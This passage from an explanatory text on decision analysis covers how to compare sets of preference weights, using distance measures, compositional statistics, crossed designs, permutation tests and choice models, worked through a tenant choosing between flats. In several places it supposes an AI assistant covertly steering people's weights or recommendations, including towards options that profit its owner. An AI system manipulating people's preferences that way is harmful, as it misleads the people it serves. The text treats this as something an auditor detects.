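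The two tenants agree completely, although the second seems to care much less about commuting. To convert her weights, the auditor doubles the commute weight, because the range on the other form is twice as long, and then divides all three weights by their new total. Danielson and Ekenberg (2015), in *The CAR Method for Using Preference Strength in Multi-criteria Decision Making*, call this dependence of weights on ranges the "weight/scale-dualism". This dependence can also hide a disagreement, because identical weights on these two forms would mean 45 euros per kilometre for one tenant and 90 for the other.

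Doubling is correct only if value is linear. Otherwise the auditor must either know each person's value function or compare exchange rates at a stated point, such as the first kilometre cut from a 15 km commute.

The lists of criteria must match too. If one list divides the commute into travel time and fares, the auditor adds the two weights together. If one list leaves out the shops, the auditor drops them from the other and rescales the remaining weights. These steps make the weights comparable, but they don't remove the psychological effects of elicitation. A commute that gained weight because it was split keeps the extra weight when the parts are added together, and a tenant who adjusted too little to a narrow range still has too high a price per kilometre after conversion. Those effects belong in the divergence because the auditor is looking for them.

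### The same facts

Two people can want the same things and still weight a criterion differently because they disagree about what it involves. In the flat example, a kilometre adds three minutes to each journey and 9 euros a month in fares. The tenant's 45 euros per kilometre could be 9 euros for fares plus 12 euros for each of the three minutes. Another tenant also values a minute at 12 euros, but believes the train is fast enough that each kilometre adds only two minutes. She would pay 33 euros per kilometre, and her commute weight would be 0.234 instead of 0.294.

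The auditor can prevent this by specifying the outcomes on the form. If everyone assumes three minutes and 9 euros per kilometre, both tenants should arrive at 45 euros.

Some people won't accept a stipulation. Someone who takes that train every day may keep thinking of two minutes, and someone else may assume that flats near work are noisy, though the form doesn't mention noise. It helps to ask people to restate the facts before they give weights, and to ask them afterwards what else they had in mind.

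Stipulated facts are particularly useful when an AI system has been talking to people. Sabour and colleagues' experiment with hidden objectives couldn't separate changes in what people cared about from changes in what they believed about the options. If everyone had read the same fact sheet before giving weights, only the changes in what they cared about should have remained. The auditor should still record what people believed before reading the sheet, because weights based on stipulated facts wouldn't show whether an assistant had helped a tenant by correcting her mistake about the train or misled her by inventing one.

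### Three measures

The two mean weight sets from Sun and colleagues' tradeoff experiment make a good test case because the same 336 people produced both. The weights were 0.592, 0.272 and 0.135 when people compared each criterion with the most important one, and 0.553, 0.331 and 0.116 when they compared each with the least important.

The simplest measure is half the sum of the absolute differences:

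$$d(w, w') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |w_i - w'_i|$$

The distance between two sets of weights is the share of the total weight that would have to move between criteria to turn one set into the other. It is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets that put all their weight on different criteria. Here the differences are 0.039, 0.059 and 0.019, and the distance is half their sum, 0.0585.

pymcdm's *Correlation module*, part of the documentation for a decision analysis library, subtracts this distance from one to get a similarity score. Shekhovtsov (2023), in *Evaluating the Performance of Subjective Weighting Methods for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, proposed a coefficient of this kind for comparing weighting methods. The tradeoff sets score 0.94, which sounds like near-perfect agreement. Yet for a tenant who ranks rent first and the commute second, a kilometre is worth 41 euros in one set and 54 in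 the other.

Rank correlation ignores the sizes of the weights and compares only their order. Spearman's version is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between criterion *i*'s ranks in the two sets and *n* is the number of criteria. The order is the same in both tradeoff sets, so the correlation is 1. This is weak evidence of agreement, because Sun and colleagues sorted each person's weights by that person's own ranking before averaging them. With three criteria, the correlation can also take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), and two random orders match one time in six.

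Rank correlation can understate large differences between sets of weights and overstate small ones. Weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 have the same order as weights of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, although turning one set into the other requires moving more than half of the total weight. With weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, moving 0.01 from the first criterion to the second changes the order.

The Aitchison distance, named after the statistician John Aitchison, compares ratios. Tang, Nordhausen and colleagues (2026), in *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data*, define it with a formula equivalent to

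$$d_A = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i<j}\big(\ln r_{ij} - \ln r'_{ij}\big)^2}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the weight of criterion *i* divided by the weight of criterion *j* in the first set, and $r'_{ij}$ is the same ratio in the second. Each pair of criteria counts once. The table works through the three pairs.

| Pair of criteria | Ratio, compared with the most important | Ratio, compared with the least important | Difference in logs |
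|---|---|---|---|
| First to second | 2.18 | 1.67 | 0.264 |
| First to third | 4.39 | 4.77 | −0.084 |
| Second to third | 2.01 | 2.85 | −0.348 |

The squared differences add up to 0.198. Dividing by the number of criteria, 3, and taking the square root gives 0.26. Some researchers, including Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei (2023) in *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM*, leave out the division, which would give 0.445 for the same weights. Readers therefore need to know the formula to interpret a published distance.

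Nobody in this experiment was steered or had any reason to change their tastes between questions, so a change of method alone can produce a divergence of 0.06, or 0.26 on the Aitchison scale. The tenant who believed in the fast train also differs from the other tenant by 0.06.

Other pairs of methods differ far more. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiment with students in Tehran, the mean weights from swing weighting and the best-worst method are 0.19 apart, and their Aitchison distance is about 0.8. A divergence of 0.10 between the weights of people questioned by an AI system and those of people questioned by an analyst using another method would give an auditor no reason for alarm.

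These figures also understate how much each person's weights differ. Opposite shifts cancel when weights are averaged across people, so the average distance between each person's two sets can't be smaller than the distance between the mean sets, and is probably much larger.

### Why weights that sum to one need care

Because weights share a fixed total, none of them can change alone. Suppose the tenant comes to care twice as much about her commute and raises its score from 50 to 100. Her commute weight rises from 0.294 to 0.455, while her rent weight falls from 0.588 to 0.455 and her shops weight from 0.118 to 0.091. An auditor who tested each weight separately would find three changes, although only her view of the commute changed. The ratio of her rent weight to her shops weight is still 5. Statisticians call data like this compositional, and Tang and colleagues warn that the fixed sum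 can produce spurious correlations between the parts.

Ratios have another advantage when both people's ranges change in the same way. The conversion then multiplies both sets of weights by the same factors and rescales them. According to *A Jensen-Shannon divergence based k-NN algorithm for missing value imputation* (2026), this should not change a distance between compositions. The table gives the three measures after the auditor converts the tradeoff sets to other commute ranges, with rent as the first criterion and the commute as the second.

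| Commute range | Half the sum of differences | Rank correlation | Aitchison distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 km | 0.041 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 5 to 15 km | 0.059 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 5 to 25 km | 0.069 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

The exchange rates are the same in every row. With the widest range, the commute has more weight than rent in one set but not in the other, so the sets no longer even rank the criteria the same way. An auditor who reports half the sum of differences or a rank correlation should therefore state the ranges, because choosing a short range can make the divergence look small.

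Dropping a criterion can also increase half the sum of differences, even when the sets disagreed on that criterion. When the auditor drops the shops, the two tradeoff sets become (0.685, 0.315) and (0.626, 0.374). Half the sum of differences rises slightly, from 0.0585 to 0.0596, while the Aitchison distance falls from 0.26 to 0.19.

Averages raise the same problem. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that analysts should never take the ordinary mean of several people's weights. They recommend the geometric mean, which multiplies *K* people's weights on a criterion, takes the *K*th root and rescales the results to sum to one. In the tradeoff sets, each participant's ratio of the first weight to the third is the same in both directions, but the ratio of the ordinary means is 4.39 in one direction and 4.77 in the other. Geometric means would give the same ratio in both directions.

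Still, "never" is too strong. In the additive model, the ordinary mean of people's weights gives each option the average of the scores those people would give it, provided they share the same value functions, and a group could reasonably want that. The two means can also be very close. Mohammadi and colleagues compared them for 148 airline passengers who had weighted five aspects of baggage handling, and the means differ by only 0.011, measured as half the sum of differences. The choice mattered more when the researchers sorted the passengers into three groups with similar weights, because about 50 passengers changed groups depending on whether the distance used ratios.

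### Zeros and very small weights

If the tenant gives the shops no weight, the Aitchison distance cannot be computed, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. How to handle the zero depends on what it means. Tang and colleagues distinguish rounded zeros, which stand for amounts too small to record, from essential zeros, which stand for a true absence. The tenant's zero is rounded if she scores in whole points and thinks the shops are worth a third of a point, but it may be essential if she has all her groceries delivered.

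For rounded zeros, analysts can replace each one with a small number and shrink the other weights so the total is still 1. A common choice is 65% of the smallest amount that can be recorded. The measured difference depends heavily on this number. Suppose one tenant's weights are 0.588, 0.294 and 0.118, and another's are 0.667, 0.333 and 0.

| Weight that replaces the zero | Aitchison distance |
|---|---|
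| 0.01 | 2.1 |
| 0.0043 (65% of one point) | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 4.0 |

Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.118, calculated without replacing any zeros. For essential zeros, Tang and colleagues reject replacement because it adds information that isn't in the data. It is more honest to report how many people gave a criterion no weight and to compare the ratios among the criteria to which both sides give weight.

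Very small weights cause a milder form of the same problem. The Aitchison distance between the weights (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.399, 0.001) is 1.9. That is seven times the distance between the tradeoff sets, even though the third criterion will hardly ever affect a choice.

*Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* (2023) questions the whole approach. It objects to the principle that conclusions about some parts of a composition must not depend on the others, because applying that principle to the data rules out zeros. The paper instead treats the principle as an assumption to build into a model when it suits the subject. For weights, the principle is reasonable when the auditor cares about exchange rates, but less so when the auditor cares about total scores. Reporting both distances takes little extra work, and a large gap between them usually means that some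 criterion has very little weight.

### Person, method, interaction and error

A distance gives the size of a divergence but not its cause. To find the cause, the auditor can treat each answer as a sum of parts:

$$y_{pmr} = \mu + P_p + M_m + I_{pm} + e_{pmr}$$

Here $y_{pmr}$ is the answer that person *p* gives with method *m* on occasion *r*, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $P_p$ is how far this person differs from others regardless of method, $M_m$ is how far the method shifts everyone's answers, $I_{pm}$ is this person's particular reaction to the method, and $e_{pmr}$ is error that changes from one occasion to the next. The logarithm of an exchange rate works better as the answer than a weight does, because weights must stay between 0 and 1 and changing one forces others to change.

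Asking each person once with each method does not provide enough data to estimate every term. If the tenant's price for a kilometre is 45 euros with swing weighting and 60 with the tradeoff procedure, while other people's answers barely differ between methods, she may react unusually to the method or she may have been careless. Distinguishing these explanations requires repeated answers with each method. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had each participant in their internet experiment use five methods in random order. This design estimates the method term well, but each person used each method only once.

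Some statistical models combine several of these terms. *Unified Bayesian Frameworks for Multi-criteria Decision-making Problems* (2022) describes each person's weights as scattered around the group's weights, with one number for how tightly they cluster. If everyone answered by the same method, the group's weights would include the method's effect, and the scatter would combine differences between people with error.

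### A crossed design

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether talking to an AI assistant changes how tenants value their commute. The auditor randomly assigns eight tenants to discuss their move with the assistant or to think about it alone. All eight then receive the same ranges and facts and answer using both swing weighting and the tradeoff procedure, in random order. The made-up results below are in euros per kilometre.

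| Tenant | Group | Swing weighting | Tradeoff procedure | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unassisted | 25 | 36 | 30 |
| 2 | Unassisted | 36 | 49 | 42 |
| 3 | Unassisted | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| 4 | Unassisted | 49 | 64 | 56 |
| 5 | Assisted | 45 | 65 | 54 |
| 6 | Assisted | 50 | 72 | 60 |
| 7 | Assisted | 56 | 71 | 63 |
| 8 | Assisted | 64 | 81 | 72 |

The geometric mean price is 43 euros for the unassisted group and 62 for the assisted group, a difference of 44%. The tradeoff procedure gives prices 37% higher than swing weighting. This gap is about the same in both groups (39% and 35%), so the assistant doesn't seem to have affected responses to one kind of question more than the other.

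If each group had used a different method, the assistant's apparent effect would have depended on which group used which. With the tradeoff procedure for the assisted tenants and swing weighting for the others, the prices would have been 72 and 36 euros, and the assistant would have seemed to double the value of a kilometre. With the methods swapped, the prices would have been 53 and 51 euros, and the assistant would have seemed to have almost no effect.

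With so few people, the 44% could be luck. A permutation test measures how often a difference that large would appear if the assistant had no effect. In that case, the eight tenants would have given the same answers in either group. There are 70 ways to choose which four tenants are labeled "assisted", and the auditor calculates the difference between the groups for each. In four of them, the difference is at least as large as the real one, in either direction. These are the actual assignment, the one in which tenants 4 and 5 trade places, and the same two with the group labels swapped. The p-value is 4/70, or 0.057, so the evidence for an effect is suggestive but not strong.

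The method effect is smaller but much easier to establish, because each tenant is compared with herself and the large differences between tenants don't obscure it. All eight tenants gave a higher price with the tradeoff procedure. If the methods made no difference, each tenant's two answers could equally well have been swapped, which gives 256 possible arrangements. Only two of them, the observed one and its reverse, are this extreme, so the p-value is 2/256, or 0.008.

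When shuffling the labels, the auditor has to keep each tenant's two answers together, because treating them as 16 independent answers would make the result look more certain than it is. The test also relies on random assignment. If tenants had chosen whether to use the assistant, those who hate commuting might have been more likely to use it, and shuffling would not reveal this.

### What a shared bias hides

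The crossed design can detect a bias that only one method has, but not one that both share. If both methods overvalue the commute by a third, every price in the table is a third too high, but the relative differences between groups and between methods are unchanged. The extra third ends up in the overall average and looks like part of what people want.

Two methods can easily share an error, for example if both use a list that divides the commute into parts or a fact sheet that exaggerates the traffic. Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Both directions of the tradeoff procedure use the same comparison of the most and least important criteria, so an error in that answer would not show up in the divergence of 0.06.

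A shared bias can also make a real disagreement look smaller. Suppose one tenant's true weights are 0.588, 0.294 and 0.118, and another's are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The distance between them is 0.21. If a method pulls everyone's weights 30% of the way towards equality, the distance shrinks by 30%, to 0.14. An auditor could conclude that an AI system had brought people closer together when its questions had only pushed everyone's measured weights towards equality.

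The design also doesn't show which group's weights are better. The assistant may have pushed tenants towards flats near work or reminded them of something they would have regretted forgetting. Comparing the groups again after a few months in their new flats would help, although living with a choice can change what people think of it.

### Noisy choices and different tastes

When analysts infer weights from choices, another effect can look like a difference in tastes. The usual model assumes that people mostly choose the better option but sometimes err, and that errors are more common when the options are close in value:

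$$\Pr(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda (V_a - V_b)}}$$

$V_a$ and $V_b$ are the values of the two options, and $\lambda$ is a scale factor that rises as choices become more consistent. Each estimated coefficient is $\lambda$ times a criterion's effect on value, because the analyst can't separate the two using the data. Noisier answers therefore shrink all the coefficients, and they are all zero for someone who chooses by tossing a coin.

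The table shows two groups of tenants who value a kilometre at 45 euros but choose with different amounts of care.

| | Careful group | Careless group |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient per euro of rent | −0.010 | −0.005 |
| Coefficient per kilometre | −0.45 | −0.225 |
| Chance of choosing a flat worth 100 euros more | 73% | 62% |
| Implied exchange rate | 45 euros per km | 45 euros per km |

An analyst who compared the coefficients per kilometre would wrongly conclude that the careless group minds commuting half as much. Dividing each coefficient by the same group's rent coefficient removes the scale factor and shows that the groups agree. Converting the coefficients to weights also removes it, because $\lambda$ appears in every term and cancels. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* derives the same proportional scaling for choices about health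 care.

The problem could easily arise in a study of AI assistance. An assistant that explains the options clearly might make people more consistent, which would raise all their coefficients without changing what they want. One that wears people out with questions might make them less consistent and lower the coefficients.

In 1993, Swait and Louviere proposed a way to test whether two groups differ in their preferences or only in noise. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, follow similar steps. The analyst estimates a separate model for each group, then a model in which both groups have the same preferences and the same noise, and then one in which they have the same preferences but the noise can differ. The analyst concludes that the groups have the same preferences if this last model fits about as well as the separate ones, and that their preferences differ if it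 fits clearly worse.

Davis and colleagues show that this test can also err in the opposite direction, leading an analyst to conclude wrongly that two groups share the same preferences. They found this by simulating 5,000 pairs of samples in which one group had real preferences and the other chose at random. The model can fit the random choosers as people with the same preferences but much noisier choices, because a scale factor near zero makes choices almost random whatever the preferences are. In their examples, the precision of the estimated scale factor affected the interpretation more than its size did. They recommend reporting the scale factor and rescaled coefficients for every group.

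Ratios have the same weakness. For people who choose almost at random, the exchange rate is one number close to zero divided by another, and it could be 5 euros per kilometre or 500. Comparisons of exchange rates therefore need margins of error. Ratios also cancel out noise only if it shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion. If tenants skip the line about the shops because it is in small print, only the shops coefficient will shrink, and no scale factor will correct that.

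### Whether the divergence changes the decision

Even a small difference between two sets of weights can change which option is best, though a large one may not. Half the sum of differences gives a quick check. Because each criterion's value runs from 0 to 1, switching sets can change the gap between two options' scores by at most twice that distance. For the tradeoff sets, the maximum change is 0.117, so any option that leads by more than that under one set also leads under the other. The 900-euro flat leads the 1,200-euro one by 0.068 under one set and 0.015 under the other. Both leads are below 0.117, so the check can't guarantee that the cheaper flat stays ahead, although it does.

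Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis also accounts for uncertainty in the weights. The analyst draws thousands of weight sets at random from those that seem possible and ranks the options under each. An option's acceptability is the share of weight sets under which it ranks first. The analyst can also average those weight sets to describe the kind of person who should choose that option.

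An analyst can compare two sets of weights by drawing random variations around each and counting how often each option comes first. Suppose a tenant's price per kilometre varies by about 20% across repeated answers (a standard deviation of 0.2 in its logarithm), and the value of being near the shops stays fixed. The cheaper flat comes first in 96% of draws around the tradeoff set that values a kilometre at 41 euros, but in only 64% of draws around the set that values it at 54 euros. The analyst would recommend the cheaper flat in both cases, but could do so confidently only in the first and should ask more questions in the second.

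Analysts sometimes use the method without asking about weights, by treating every possible set as equally likely. This assumption isn't neutral. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, point out that simulations with random weights depend heavily on how the analyst generates them. One approach draws weights evenly from all sets that sum to one. Another draws a score between 0 and 100 for each criterion and then divides by the total. The flat example shows how much the choice of approach can matter.

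| How the analyst draws the weights | Cheaper flat comes first |
|---|---|
| Evenly from all sets that sum to one | 55% |
| A random score for each criterion, then rescaled | 49% |
| Evenly from all sets that sum to one, with a commute range of 5 to 25 km | 74% |
| Evenly from all sets that rank rent first, the commute second and the shops third | 70% |

Which flat is more likely to come first depends on which of the two ways of drawing weights is used. Widening the commute range has an even bigger effect, because when a random weight is spread over a wider range, each kilometre counts for less. An AI system that ran such an analysis could favour either flat without asking the tenant anything.

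The differences between standard methods are a useful baseline here too. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, direct rating and swing weighting ranked the same job first for 86% of participants, and SMART and the tradeoff procedure did so for 80%. All five methods produced the same complete ranking of the three jobs for 56%. If an AI system's questions gave 15% of people a different best option, that would be similar to the effect of switching between two respectable methods. It would be more worrying if most of those people moved towards the same option, particularly one that earned the system's owner more money.

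How large an effect looks can depend on whether it is measured in prices or in decisions. If being 100 m nearer the shops is worth 45 euros to each of the eight tenants, the 1,200-euro flat is the better choice for anyone who values a kilometre at more than 57.50 euros. Swing weighting puts none of the unassisted tenants and one of the assisted ones above that threshold, while the tradeoff procedure puts two of the unassisted tenants and all four of the assisted ones above it. The assistant affected the price of a kilometre more than the choice of method did, but switching methods would change the recommendation for five of the eight tenants.
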